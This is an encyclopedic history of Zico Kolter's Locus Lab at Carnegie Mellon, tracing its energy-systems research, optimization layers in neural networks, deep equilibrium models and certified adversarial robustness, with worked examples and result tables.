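# Zico Kolter's Locus Lab at Carnegie Mellon: founding, members and phases of research

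## Kolter's training, the start of the group and its energy research, to 2016

Locus Lab is the machine learning research group of J. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh who has headed its Machine Learning Department since 2024. The group's early work applied machine learning to energy systems. Later it put optimization solvers inside neural networks and looked for proofs that a network would withstand tampering with its inputs. From 2023 it worked heavily on the safety of large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots and software agents. The group's name stands for "Learning, Optimization, and Control, for Uncertain Systems". By 2019 the name mattered mainly as the label on the group's code releases on GitHub, a site for sharing software, as Kolter wrote in LocusLab's *Welcome to our new blog*.

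Locus Lab is one professor's group, not an institute, and has no recorded founding event. In practice it began when Kolter arrived at CMU, around 2012 or 2013. When Carnegie Mellon announced his appointment as department head in June 2024, it said he had arrived 11 years earlier, which would be about 2013. Other biographies give 2012.

### From walking robots to electricity

According to Carnegie Mellon University's profile page, *Zico Kolter*, he earned a bachelor's degree at Georgetown, finished a PhD at Stanford in 2010 and held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT from 2010 to 2012. He came to energy research late in this period. His first papers, from 2003 on, were with Marcus Maloof, on programs that learn to detect malicious software and on learning from data whose patterns change over time. At Stanford he worked with Andrew Ng, mostly on robots, especially LittleDog, a four-legged robot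 that had to cross rough terrain. dblp's bibliography of his publications, *J. Zico Kolter*, lists his 2010 thesis as "Learning and control with inaccurate models". The title points to a persistent problem in robotics, which is that a controller has to work even though the equations for a leg on uneven ground are never quite right.

Kolter wrote his first energy paper in 2010, at the end of his time at Stanford. It presented a method, developed with Siddharth Batra and Ng, for splitting a home's electricity use by appliance. At MIT, energy became his main subject. He studied how to predict the energy use of buildings with Joseph Ferreira and returned to the appliance problem with Tommi Jaakkola. In a project that was still partly robotics, he worked with Zachary Jackowski and Russ Tedrake to build a small wind turbine that used learning to control itself.

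Kolter continued to work on energy at CMU. His *Courses* page lists a class on computational methods for the smart grid in fall 2013. That November, in *Data Analytics for Energy Systems*, Kolter (2013) observed that power engineers had mostly built their simulations from physical laws, and asked what the growing amount of sensor data could add. His papers over the next few years, many written with CMU engineers, covered heating and cooling loads that can shift their demand, wind farm maintenance, and steel plants that schedule production around the grid's needs.

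### Networks, gradients and convex problems

Almost none of this early work used neural networks, but their relationship to the methods it did use is central to the group's later history. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output on. Training the network means changing the weights until its outputs match a set of examples. This is done using the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight, that show how fast the error rises as each weight increases. If the slope for one weight is 2, lowering that weight by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.02. Training makes small corrections like this to all the weights at once, many thousands of times.

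Constrained optimization means finding the best choice within stated limits, such as how much power each plant should generate to minimize total cost while supply equals demand and no plant exceeds its capacity. Convex optimization covers the cases where the quantity to minimize is bowl-shaped and the set of allowed choices has no gaps or dents. Any local minimum is then also the global one, so a solver can stop when it finds no improvement nearby. Training a neural network has no such guarantee. Much of Kolter's energy research consisted of finding convex versions of problems that were not originally convex.

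### One meter, many appliances

Energy disaggregation means estimating how much electricity each appliance uses from a building's total reading. It was meant to help people save electricity, since earlier studies had found that people use less when they can see which appliance is using it. Kolter and Jaakkola (2012), in *Approximate Inference in Additive Factorial HMMs with Application to Energy Disaggregation*, treated each appliance as a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves between a few unobserved states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In the additive factorial version, several HMMs run side by side, and the meter reading is the sum of their outputs plus noise.

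Take a fridge that draws 150 watts and a kettle that draws 1,500. The possible readings are 0, 150, 1,500 and 1,650 watts, and each identifies the states of both appliances. With ten on/off appliances there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations behind every reading, and many of them add up to nearly the same total. Real appliances often have more than two power levels; at four levels each, ten of them give over a million combinations. The aim is to find the sequence of states that minimizes

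½ Σₜ (yₜ − Σᵢ μᵢ(xᵢₜ))² / σ² + Σₜ,ᵢ −log Pᵢ(xᵢₜ | xᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the meter reading at time t, xᵢₜ the state of appliance i, μᵢ its power draw in that state, σ² the noise and Pᵢ the probability of the move it has just made. The left-hand sum penalizes a poor fit to the meter and the right-hand one penalizes implausible switching. Kolter and Jaakkola knew of no exact way to solve this short of enumerating all the states, so they needed an approximation.

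An obvious approximation is to let states take fractional values, which makes the problem convex. It works badly, and the fridge and kettle show why: a kettle that is one-tenth on explains a reading of 150 watts perfectly. Kolter and Jaakkola got around this by looking at the jumps between successive readings and requiring that at most one appliance change state at a time. They proved that, as the interval between readings shrinks, the chance of two appliances ever switching in the same interval shrinks in proportion. (It also grows with the square of the number of appliances, so a busy house needs fast sampling.)

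Under that rule, each possible switch has a fixed penalty, the squared gap between the observed jump and the jump the switch would produce. For a jump of 150 watts, the penalty for the fridge turning on is zero. For the kettle, it is 1,350², or about 1.8 million before the adjustment for noise. Turning the kettle one-tenth on now adds a tenth of that, about 182,000, plus nine-tenths of the penalty for leaving the jump unexplained. Fractional switches therefore no longer avoid a penalty, and in practice the solutions were almost entirely whole states.

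Fitting only the jumps lets small errors accumulate, so the full method fits the jumps and the totals together. It also includes a component that accounts for power from appliances not in the model, and the optimization problem remains convex.

To test the method, Kolter and Jaakkola recorded one home's total power for two weeks. They also metered the individual circuits, but only to check the answers. They picked out stretches of the total where power rose and later fell back, grouped similar ones, and got nine typical appliance patterns. They compared their method with structured mean field, a standard approximation that works out the appliances one after another and tends to get stuck with its early guesses. In the results below, precision is the share of the energy assigned to a circuit that belonged there, and recall is the share of the circuit's energy that the method found.

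| Circuit | Kolter and Jaakkola (precision / recall) | Structured mean field (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 97.5% / 66.1% | 96.8% / 4.1% |
| Bathroom outlets | 82.7% / 70.8% | 50.1% / 9.1% |
| Electronics | 41.6% / 0.8% | 41.4% / 0.3% |
| Kitchen outlets 1 | 37.5% / 12.9% | 10.2% / 47.8% |
| Furnace | 91.7% / 70.8% | 12.6% / 15.3% |
| Kitchen outlets 2 | 45.2% / 16.0% | 13.3% / 24.8% |
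| Washer-dryer | 98.8% / 73.6% | 89.3% / 76.7% |
| All seven circuits | 87.2% / 60.3% | 35.5% / 45.1% |

The overall gain is large but uneven. The method picked out appliances with distinctive patterns almost perfectly, but mostly could not do the same for the kitchen outlets and electronics, whose patterns resembled those of devices on other circuits. Full recall was impossible because devices outside the nine patterns used some of the power. The test also covered only one house, and the method's settings were tuned on one day of its data, so the results are better evidence for the inference method than for how a commercial product would perform across many homes. In 2022, the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS gave the paper its Test of Time Award, ten years after the paper appeared there.

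### Forecasting wind and demand

The first substantial result from CMU concerned forecasting. A grid operator needs predictions for many places and hours at once, and their errors go together: if the wind at one farm drops sooner than expected, it has probably dropped at the neighboring farm too. Wytock and Kolter (2013), in *Sparse Gaussian Conditional Random Fields*, used a model that predicts all these quantities jointly. Given inputs x, such as weather forecasts and recent output, it assigns the outcomes y a probability

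p(y | x) ∝ exp(−yᵀΛy − 2xᵀΘy)

The matrix Θ links inputs to outputs, and Λ links the outputs to one another. A zero in Λ means that two outputs have no direct connection once the inputs and all the other outputs are known. Seven wind farms over 48 hours give 336 outputs, and with 3,417 inputs the two matrices hold about 1.2 million separate numbers, too many to estimate without constraints from a limited record. So Wytock and Kolter added a penalty on the absolute size of the entries, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Without the penalty, the model is equivalent to ordinary least squares, so any gain over least squares comes from this sparsity.

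They were one of several groups that arrived at the model independently within about a year, and they credited Kyung-Ah Sohn and Seyoung Kim as the first source. Their own early version was a 2012 workshop paper, which suggests that the CMU work was under way by then. They added a much faster algorithm and a proof that the number of examples needed to recover the right connections grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs and outputs. The proof assumes that the true connections are not too correlated with the false ones, a condition they admitted often fails in practice.

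The wind data came from a 2012 forecasting contest with 134 entrants. Wytock and Kolter had entered with least squares and carefully built features, finishing in the top five and 2.5% behind the winner. With the same features, the sparse model cut the error by 5.5%. That appears to put it ahead of the winning entry, though they ran it after the contest had ended.

They also predicted electricity demand over the next 24 hours in 15 zones of PJM, which coordinates the grid in several eastern US states. The model's inputs included PJM's own forecasts, and its error was 19% lower than theirs. It corrected those forecasts by using what the zones had in common, so a utility could adopt it without replacing its existing system.

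The new algorithm approximates the objective near the current point with a quadratic, takes a step toward the quadratic's minimum, and repeats. In each round it updates only the entries that are already nonzero or whose slope exceeds the penalty, which are a small fraction of the total. On an artificial problem with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it reached high precision in about 81 seconds, while two established methods had not reached the same precision after two hours.

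Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a National Science Foundation project that extended the model to data that do not follow a bell curve and to predicting when people occupy buildings. Wytock and Kolter thought the important next step was to develop control algorithms that could plan using such probabilistic forecasts. Priya Donti later worked on a similar problem in the group.

### General solvers, and the people who wrote them

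In both projects, the problem was convex and so in theory had a single best answer, but finding it at a realistic size still took custom code. Kolter and Jaakkola had to pair a generic solver with a special routine for one term that generic solvers handle poorly, and Wytock and Kolter wrote their own algorithm from scratch. A researcher with a new convex model could expect to write custom code too.

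Wytock's CMU doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Optimization* (2016), addressed that gap with a method that breaks a convex problem into a sum of simple functions, each with a fast proximal operator. For a function f and a starting point v, this operator returns the x that minimizes f(x) + ½(x − v)², which keeps f small while staying close to v. When f is the absolute value, the operator moves 3 to 2 and 0.5 to 0. Small values become zero, the same effect that made the forecasting model sparse. A general solver can then handle each function separately and reconcile the results, and users can add their own fast routines for particular functions. On a single processor core, this was significantly faster than existing general solvers, which first translate every problem into one standard form. Wytock's test problems came largely from the grid: forecasting, disaggregation and preventing failures in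 small local networks.

In 2015 Alnur Ali and Kolter, with Steven Diamond and Stephen Boyd, published a framework for stating convex problems that involve random quantities. Po-Wei Wang worked with Wytock and Kolter on a fast general solver in 2016, and Ali, Eric Wong and Kolter followed with another in 2017. By then the group was moving to neural networks. Wang later built a logic solver into a network, and Wong worked on provable robustness.

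It is harder to establish who was formally Kolter's student in these years, because his co-authors were not necessarily members of his lab. The evidence is clearest for Ali, whom the Krell Institute lists as a fellow from 2014 to 2018 with Kolter as his adviser. ORISE's *Meet Alnur Ali*, a later biography, mentions only his work with the statistician Ryan Tibshirani, who wrote papers with both men, so the supervision may well have been joint. Ali had worked at Microsoft for several years before his PhD, and afterwards became a postdoctoral scholar with John Duchi at Stanford. For Wytock, Wang and Wong, the evidence from this period is their papers with Kolter, and the catalog entry for Wytock's thesis does not list an adviser.

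Wytock is the one who kept working on electricity. His career profile on The Org lists him at Google from 2005 to 2015, overlapping with his doctorate, and then as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford until 2017, the year he founded Gridmatic. The company predicts electricity markets and, according to a 2023 release on Business Wire, sells businesses clean power matched to their hourly consumption.

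## Optimization solvers and equilibrium models inside neural networks, 2016 to 2022

In the group's energy projects, forecasting and planning were separate. A model predicted demand or wind, and a solver could then use the prediction to choose a schedule. If both were part of one network, the forecasting model could be adjusted when its predictions led to bad schedules. But training such a network requires a gradient through every step, and a solver repeats a calculation until its answer stops improving, so it is not obvious how that answer changes with the inputs. In 2016 Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Kolter took a first step with networks whose output is a convex function of the input. To train them, they derived gradients for one particular optimization problem, and the next step was to do the same for a whole class of problems.

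### A solver as a layer

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built an optimization layer, a part of a neural network whose output is the solution of an optimization problem. They used quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimize ½ zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

The previous layer can supply any of Q, q, A, b, G and h, or training can adjust them like ordinary weights. Amos and Kolter computed the gradient from the solution alone, rather than recording every solver step and working backwards through them, which makes the network much larger. At the solution, a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions must hold. They give each inequality constraint a multiplier λ, which measures how strongly the constraint affects the solution and is zero if the constraint has slack.

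Take a layer that returns the z closest to x subject to z ≤ 1. It minimizes ½(z − x)², and its KKT conditions are

z − x + λ = 0 and λ(z − 1) = 0

with λ ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1. If x = 0.4, then z = 0.4 and λ = 0. If x = 1.7, z stops at 1 and λ = 0.7. Now let x change by a tiny amount dx. The conditions must still hold afterwards, so the changes in z and λ have to satisfy

dz + dλ = dx and λ dz + (z − 1) dλ = 0

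At x = 0.4, the second equation becomes −0.6 dλ = 0, so λ stays at zero, z moves exactly as much as x, and the gradient is 1. At x = 1.7, the equation becomes 0.7 dz = 0, so z does not move and the gradient is 0. At x = 1 there is a corner and no single gradient, but Amos and Kolter proved that, under mild conditions, such points make up a negligible share of the possible inputs. With many variables the method is the same, but the changes come from a large system of linear equations.

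The output also has a gradient with respect to the limit. If an adjustable h replaces the fixed limit of 1, then at x = 1.7 the output z equals h, and raising h by 0.01 raises z by 0.01. Training can therefore adjust the constraints, so a network can learn rules that nobody has written down.

Amos and Kolter tested this on Sudoku with a 4×4 grid. They trained the network on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without giving it the rules, and tested it on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained a network with ten convolutional layers, the kind usually used for images. The convolutional network overfitted the training puzzles, while OptNet learned most of the constraints within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles. Only 288 completed 4×4 grids obey the rules, so most of the test solutions had probably appeared in training, which made the test easier than it sounds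 for both networks.

OptNet's results were less encouraging in an experiment on removing noise from signals. A standard convex method had a test error of 16.5, and an ordinary network had an error of 29.8. An OptNet layer with random starting values did worse than both, with an error of 53.3. When Amos and Kolter started the layer from the standard method and tuned it, the error fell to 14.4. At least for this task, the layer was better for improving a known convex model than for learning one from scratch.

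The main drawback was the time needed to solve an optimization problem for every example in every pass. That time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, compared with the square for an ordinary layer, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at under 1,000 dimensions. To reach even that size, they wrote a solver that handles a whole batch of problems at once on a GPU. It solved 128 random problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in an average of 0.18 seconds. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds, but it ran on a four-core CPU, so some of the gap comes from the hardware. Once the solver has finished, computing the gradient takes little extra time because it can reuse the solver's most time-consuming calculation.

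### Training a forecaster on the cost of its errors

The same month, Priya Donti, who belonged to CMU's computer science department and its department of engineering and public policy, took the idea back to the power grid. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) considered an operator who must schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours. In their test, each unit of shortage carried 100 times the penalty of a unit of excess. Forecasters normally train models on squared error, which penalizes a forecast equally for being one unit too low or one unit too high.

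Their system first predicts the demand for each hour. A solver then picks the schedule with the lowest expected cost, within a limit on how fast output can change from hour to hour. Once the actual demand is known, the system computes the schedule's actual cost and uses OptNet's method to pass the gradient of that cost back through the solver to the forecasting model's weights.

Training a forecasting model on the cost of the resulting schedule helps only because forecasts are imperfect, since a perfect forecast would also produce the best schedule. Donti and colleagues assumed that forecast errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. They knew this was false, but it keeps the scheduling problem easy to solve. Training on cost can shift the forecasts to partly offset the harm from this assumption.

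They trained the forecasters on seven years of grid data and tested them on the next 1.75. The forecaster trained on squared error made more accurate predictions, as expected, but the one trained on cost led to schedules that scored 38.6% better. A simpler method, giving extra weight to the costly training examples, achieved much of this gain, and training on cost improved on it by 8.6%. However, the simpler method gave very erratic results and only works when each decision has its own separate cost. The penalties were also stand-ins for an operator's real costs. In a second test, on when to charge and discharge a large battery, training on cost did better on average in all four settings, but the differences were not statistically significant.

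Donti and colleagues credited Yoshua Bengio with an earlier example of training on the final cost, a financial forecaster he had tuned on trading returns in 1997. They also noted that Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas were working on a similar method for linear programs at the same time.

### Logic, general convex problems and the grid again

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) applied Po-Wei Wang's fast solvers to logic. Its neural network layer approximately solves the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. After learning from examples alone, the layer solved 98.3% of unseen 9×9 Sudoku puzzles.

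In *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019), Agrawal and Amos, with Shane Barratt, Stephen Boyd, Steven Diamond and Kolter, extended CVXPY, a popular Python tool for stating convex problems. The extension let users turn a wide range of those problems into network layers without deriving any gradients. Amos had by then moved to Facebook AI. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the extension the field's next major advance.

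In *DC3* (2021), Donti, Rolnick and Kolter judged that optimization layers required too much computation to be a general way to enforce constraints. Their network instead predicts only some of the variables, calculates the rest from the equality constraints, and then takes a few gradient steps to repair any violated limits. They applied it to setting power plant output under the full physics of alternating current, a nonconvex problem. *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) still used DC3 as a baseline. dblp lists Donti and Kolter as co-authors of a 2025 paper on using computing to decarbonize infrastructure.

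### Replacing depth with an equilibrium

An optimization layer is an example of an implicit layer, which sets a condition that the output must meet and leaves open how to find it. Shaojie Bai, a researcher at CMU, applied this idea to almost an entire network. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from networks that use the same weights in every layer. These worked surprisingly well, and as the layers went on, each one tended to change the result less. Bai and colleagues asked what would happen with infinitely many layers. If the process settles down, the final result z satisfies

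z = f(z, x)

where f is the repeated layer and x is the input, which enters again at every repetition. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) solves this equation directly. Its output is the fixed point, the value that the layer leaves unchanged.

Suppose f(z, x) = 0.5z + x and x = 1. Starting from z = 0, repeating the layer gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The implicit function theorem lets us find the gradient by differentiating both sides of z = 0.5z + x at the fixed point. This gives dz = 0.5 dz + dx, so dz = 2 dx and the gradient with respect to x is 2. If a weight w replaces the 0.5, the same method gives dz = w dz + z dw, so the gradient with respect to w is z / (1 − w). At w = 0.5 and z = 2, this is 2 / 0.5 = 4.

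Neither calculation uses the values 1, 1.5 and 1.75. An ordinary network must store the output of every layer during training, because the gradient calculation works back through all of them. A DEQ needs only the fixed point and the slopes there, so the memory for the gradient does not grow with the number of repetitions. The gradient also does not depend on how the solver reached the fixed point, so Bai and colleagues could use Broyden's method, which estimates the slopes as it goes and usually needs fewer steps than plain repetition.

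Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda had trained networks through their fixed points in the late 1980s, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. Doing this at scale with modern designs was new. The main test used WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million words, and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Weights | Perplexity | Training memory |
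|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 16 layers | 165 million | 24.3 | 8.5 GB |
| DEQ version | 172 million | 24.2 | 2.7 GB |
| TrellisNet, 70 layers | 180 million | 29.2 | 24.7 GB |
| DEQ version | 180 million | 29.0 | 3.3 GB |

The DEQs matched networks of the same size while using much less memory, and Bai and colleagues put the largest saving at 88%. The comparison with TrellisNet somewhat overstates the DEQ's advantage, because engineers can already save memory by storing only some layers and recomputing the others. TrellisNet needed 5.2 GB with that technique, which reduces the DEQ's saving to about 37%. The largest Transformer-XL did much better than any DEQ, with a perplexity of 18.7. Bai and colleagues did not build a DEQ to match it, and pointed out that much of its memory use came from things other than depth.

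### Speed and stability

The DEQs took 2.4 to 2.8 times as long to train as the networks they replaced, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as long to run. They also got slower as training went on. In the example above, where w is 0.5, each repetition halves the distance to the answer, so ten repetitions reduce it about a thousandfold. If training raises w to 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 repetitions. At w = 1 the equation becomes z = z + 1, which has no solution. At w = 1.5 the solution is −2, but repeating the layer moves z away from it. A better solver can still find it, though in a real network it isn't guaranteed to.

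Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, restricted the weights so that exactly one fixed point always exists. In the example, this means keeping w below 1 by some margin m. For a matrix of weights W, they wrote

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Any choice of A and B satisfies the restriction, so training can adjust both freely. The restriction is looser than it may seem. It allows w = −3, for which plain repetition swings ever more wildly, even though z = −3z + 1 has the single solution 0.25. Moving only a quarter of the way to the new value each time reaches 0.25 at once. Winston and Kolter showed that such methods are guaranteed to converge with suitable step sizes. The proof treats the network's nonlinear functions as proximal operators, the building blocks of Wytock's general solver.

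In Winston and Kolter's experiments, ordinary DEQs of the same design failed to train, breaking down within the first few passes through the data, while the restricted ones trained reliably. The best restricted model correctly classified 89% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Earlier models with a similar guarantee had reached at most 73.4% before training failed. An ordinary network gets 93%, though it has ten times as many weights. Winston and Kolter tested only on small images.

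Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, considered this solution too rigid to scale. They instead added a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of f with respect to z, to discourage steep slopes without forbidding them. (In the example, the Jacobian is the number w.) On WikiText-103 this matrix has about 110,000 rows for a single input, too many to write out. So they multiplied it by a random vector and penalized the squared length of the result, which on average equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

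The penalty cut the number of times the language model had to evaluate its layer from 30 to 12, and its training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of Transformer-XL. Perplexity got slightly worse, rising from 24.0 to 24.9. On the ImageNet photo collection, a DEQ reached 76.8% accuracy with the penalty and 15 evaluations, compared with 77.5% without the penalty and 30 evaluations. Bai and colleagues said they had reduced the growing instability but not eliminated it.

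### Where equilibrium models found a use

Implicit layers had become a distinct research topic by 2020, when Kolter helped teach a tutorial on them at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The group continued to work on DEQs. Ashwini Pokle and Zhengyang Geng used them in image generators, and a 2023 project applied them to physical systems in a steady state.

Elsewhere, one of the clearest uses of DEQs is reconstructing images from incomplete or noisy measurements. *Equivariant Deep Equilibrium Models for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) describes a layer that moves the image closer to the measurements and then cleans it up with a trained network. At the fixed point, the clean-up undoes any change the first step makes, so the image stays the same. An equilibrium is therefore a natural way to define a balance between fitting the measurements and looking like a clean image. *Recovering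 Pulse Waves from Video Using Deep Unrolling and Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) uses DEQs to measure heart rate from video, and lists earlier uses in tracking motion between video frames and locating facial features.

Speed was still a problem for deep equilibrium models in 2026. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) presents a way to reach a good answer in a few steps. With a single step, the model's perplexity on WikiText-103 was within 2.7 points of an ordinary convolutional network's. That is a weak baseline if the network resembles the generic one in Bai and colleagues' 2019 comparison, which had a perplexity of 45.2.

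The idea has also returned to language models through looped models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to do more computation on a problem. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built theirs on the DEQ equation and its implicit gradient. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) also treats looped reasoning as a search for a fixed point. It separates the question of whether a fixed point exists from the question of whether repeating the block will reach it, both of which had already been problems for DEQs.

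## Provable robustness and the study of how networks train, from 2017

While Amos and Donti were putting solvers inside networks, Eric Wong and Kolter were using convex optimization to try to prove that no slight change to a network's input could change its answer. In 2017, an attacker could fool almost any image classifier with such a change.

### Adversarial examples and broken defenses

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such examples for deep networks by searching for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. To guide the search, they used the slope of the error with respect to the pixels, rather than the weights as in training. Barely visible changes made one network label a set of different photographs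 as ostriches.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise made the images hardly readable, but far smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. A simple weighted sum shows how this can happen. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, changing each pixel by 0.1 in the more harmful direction moves the sum by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.14.

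Some of the examples also fooled networks trained on different images, so keeping a model secret offered limited protection. Researchers proposed many defenses and tested them against the attacks they knew about. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke distillation, a defense proposed in 2016. Many of the defenses at the 2018 ICLR, a machine learning conference, were broken before reviewers had finished reading the papers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine unproven defenses from the conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which attackers could work around.

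A failed attack shows only that one attack failed. A proof would also cover attacks that nobody had invented yet.

### Enclosing every possible output

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter assumed that an attacker could change each pixel by at most ε. The outputs a network can produce under this limit form a complicated, nonconvex set. Wong and Kolter enclosed this set in a larger convex one and looked for the worst case there.

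The network's nonlinear units cause the complications. A common unit, the ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input stays between −1 and 3 under all allowed changes, its graph is a bent line from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) to (3, 3). Wong and Kolter replaced this line with the triangle with those corners, so an input of 1 can give any output from 1 to 1.5, instead of exactly 1 as in the real network. Doing this for every unit produces a convex set that contains every output the network can reach, plus some that it can't.

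For each rival class, the method then finds the point in this set where the correct class has the smallest lead. If all of these leads are positive, no allowed change can alter the answer, and the input is certified as robust. If any lead is negative, the method can't certify the input, even though the network may still be robust there, because the worst point may be one that no allowed change can produce.

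Solving this problem exactly for every image and every rival class would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter used duality, which gives a guaranteed bound without a full solution. For example, one might want to minimize 2a + 3b when a + b must be at least 4 and neither number can be negative. Doubling the constraint gives 2a + 2b ≥ 8, and 2a + 3b is at least as large as 2a + 2b, so the minimum cannot be below 8. A multiplier of 1 gives a bound of 4, which is weaker but still valid. Wong and Kolter showed that good multipliers for their problem come from a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. They applied the same technique layer by layer to find the range of each unit's input. The whole calculation has a gradient, so they could train the network to reduce its worst-case error directly.

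They tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The attack in the table, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that raise the error and brings the change back within the limit whenever it goes over.

| MNIST error rate | Ordinary training | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 1.07% | 1.80% |
| Under the PGD attack | 81.68% | 4.11% |
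| Proven upper limit for any attack | 100% | 5.82% |

The robust network's true worst-case error therefore lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. The only comparable bound at the time was 35%, which Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues obtained for a two-layer network.

MNIST is an easy dataset, though, and on photographs of house numbers the proven error was above 40%, even with a limit ten times smaller. Training the MNIST network took five hours on one GPU and 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. The method also needed a separate pass for every input dimension, so it was infeasible for ImageNet photographs.

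Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, estimated the slowest terms with random projections, so that computation grew in proportion to the network's size rather than its square. They also extended the method to more modern network designs. The proven error on MNIST fell to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel limited to 2 out of 255 brightness levels, it fell from 80% to 36.4%, so an attacker might still succeed on more than a third of the images. The method still could not scale to ImageNet.

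### Certifying by majority vote

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter got to ImageNet by avoiding any analysis of the network's interior. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the vote is lopsided, a small change to the image cannot overturn it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning class stays the same for every change smaller than

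R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, pA is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The radius R is an ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

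With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker with this budget could change one pixel by about 163 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

The proof is based on the worst-case network that would give these probabilities. Moving the image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies, and the majority is most fragile when the boundary between the two classes is straight and at right angles to the move. If 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the center, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. A move of 0.64 toward the boundary ties the vote, and any shorter move leaves the majority intact. Because such a network could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing to certify an ImageNet classifier, and Bai Li and colleagues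 had improved their guarantee, but both proofs gave smaller radii.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can calculate pA exactly, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left up to a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius is a little under 4σ. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

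At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed network was correct and certified on 49% of the ImageNet test photographs, which span 1,000 categories. More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys detail, so accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

### Borrowing an image generator

The network in a smoothing scheme must classify very noisy images, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained theirs on noisy images. Hadi Salman and colleagues later placed a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier, but they had to train that network specially. By 2022, much better noise removers were freely available in the form of diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise.

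*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) was a collaboration between Google researchers and Leslie Rice, Mingjie Sun and Kolter. For ImageNet, they combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier without training either one themselves. They matched the smoothing noise to a stage of the diffusion process and removed it in one step. This worked better than the usual gradual process, which they suspected destroys information by adding fresh noise at each stage.

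| ImageNet radius | Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (certified / unaltered accuracy) | Carlini and colleagues (certified / unaltered accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% / 67% | 71.1% / 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% / 57% | 54.3% / 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% / 57% | 29.5% / 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% / 44% | 13.1% / 60.0% |

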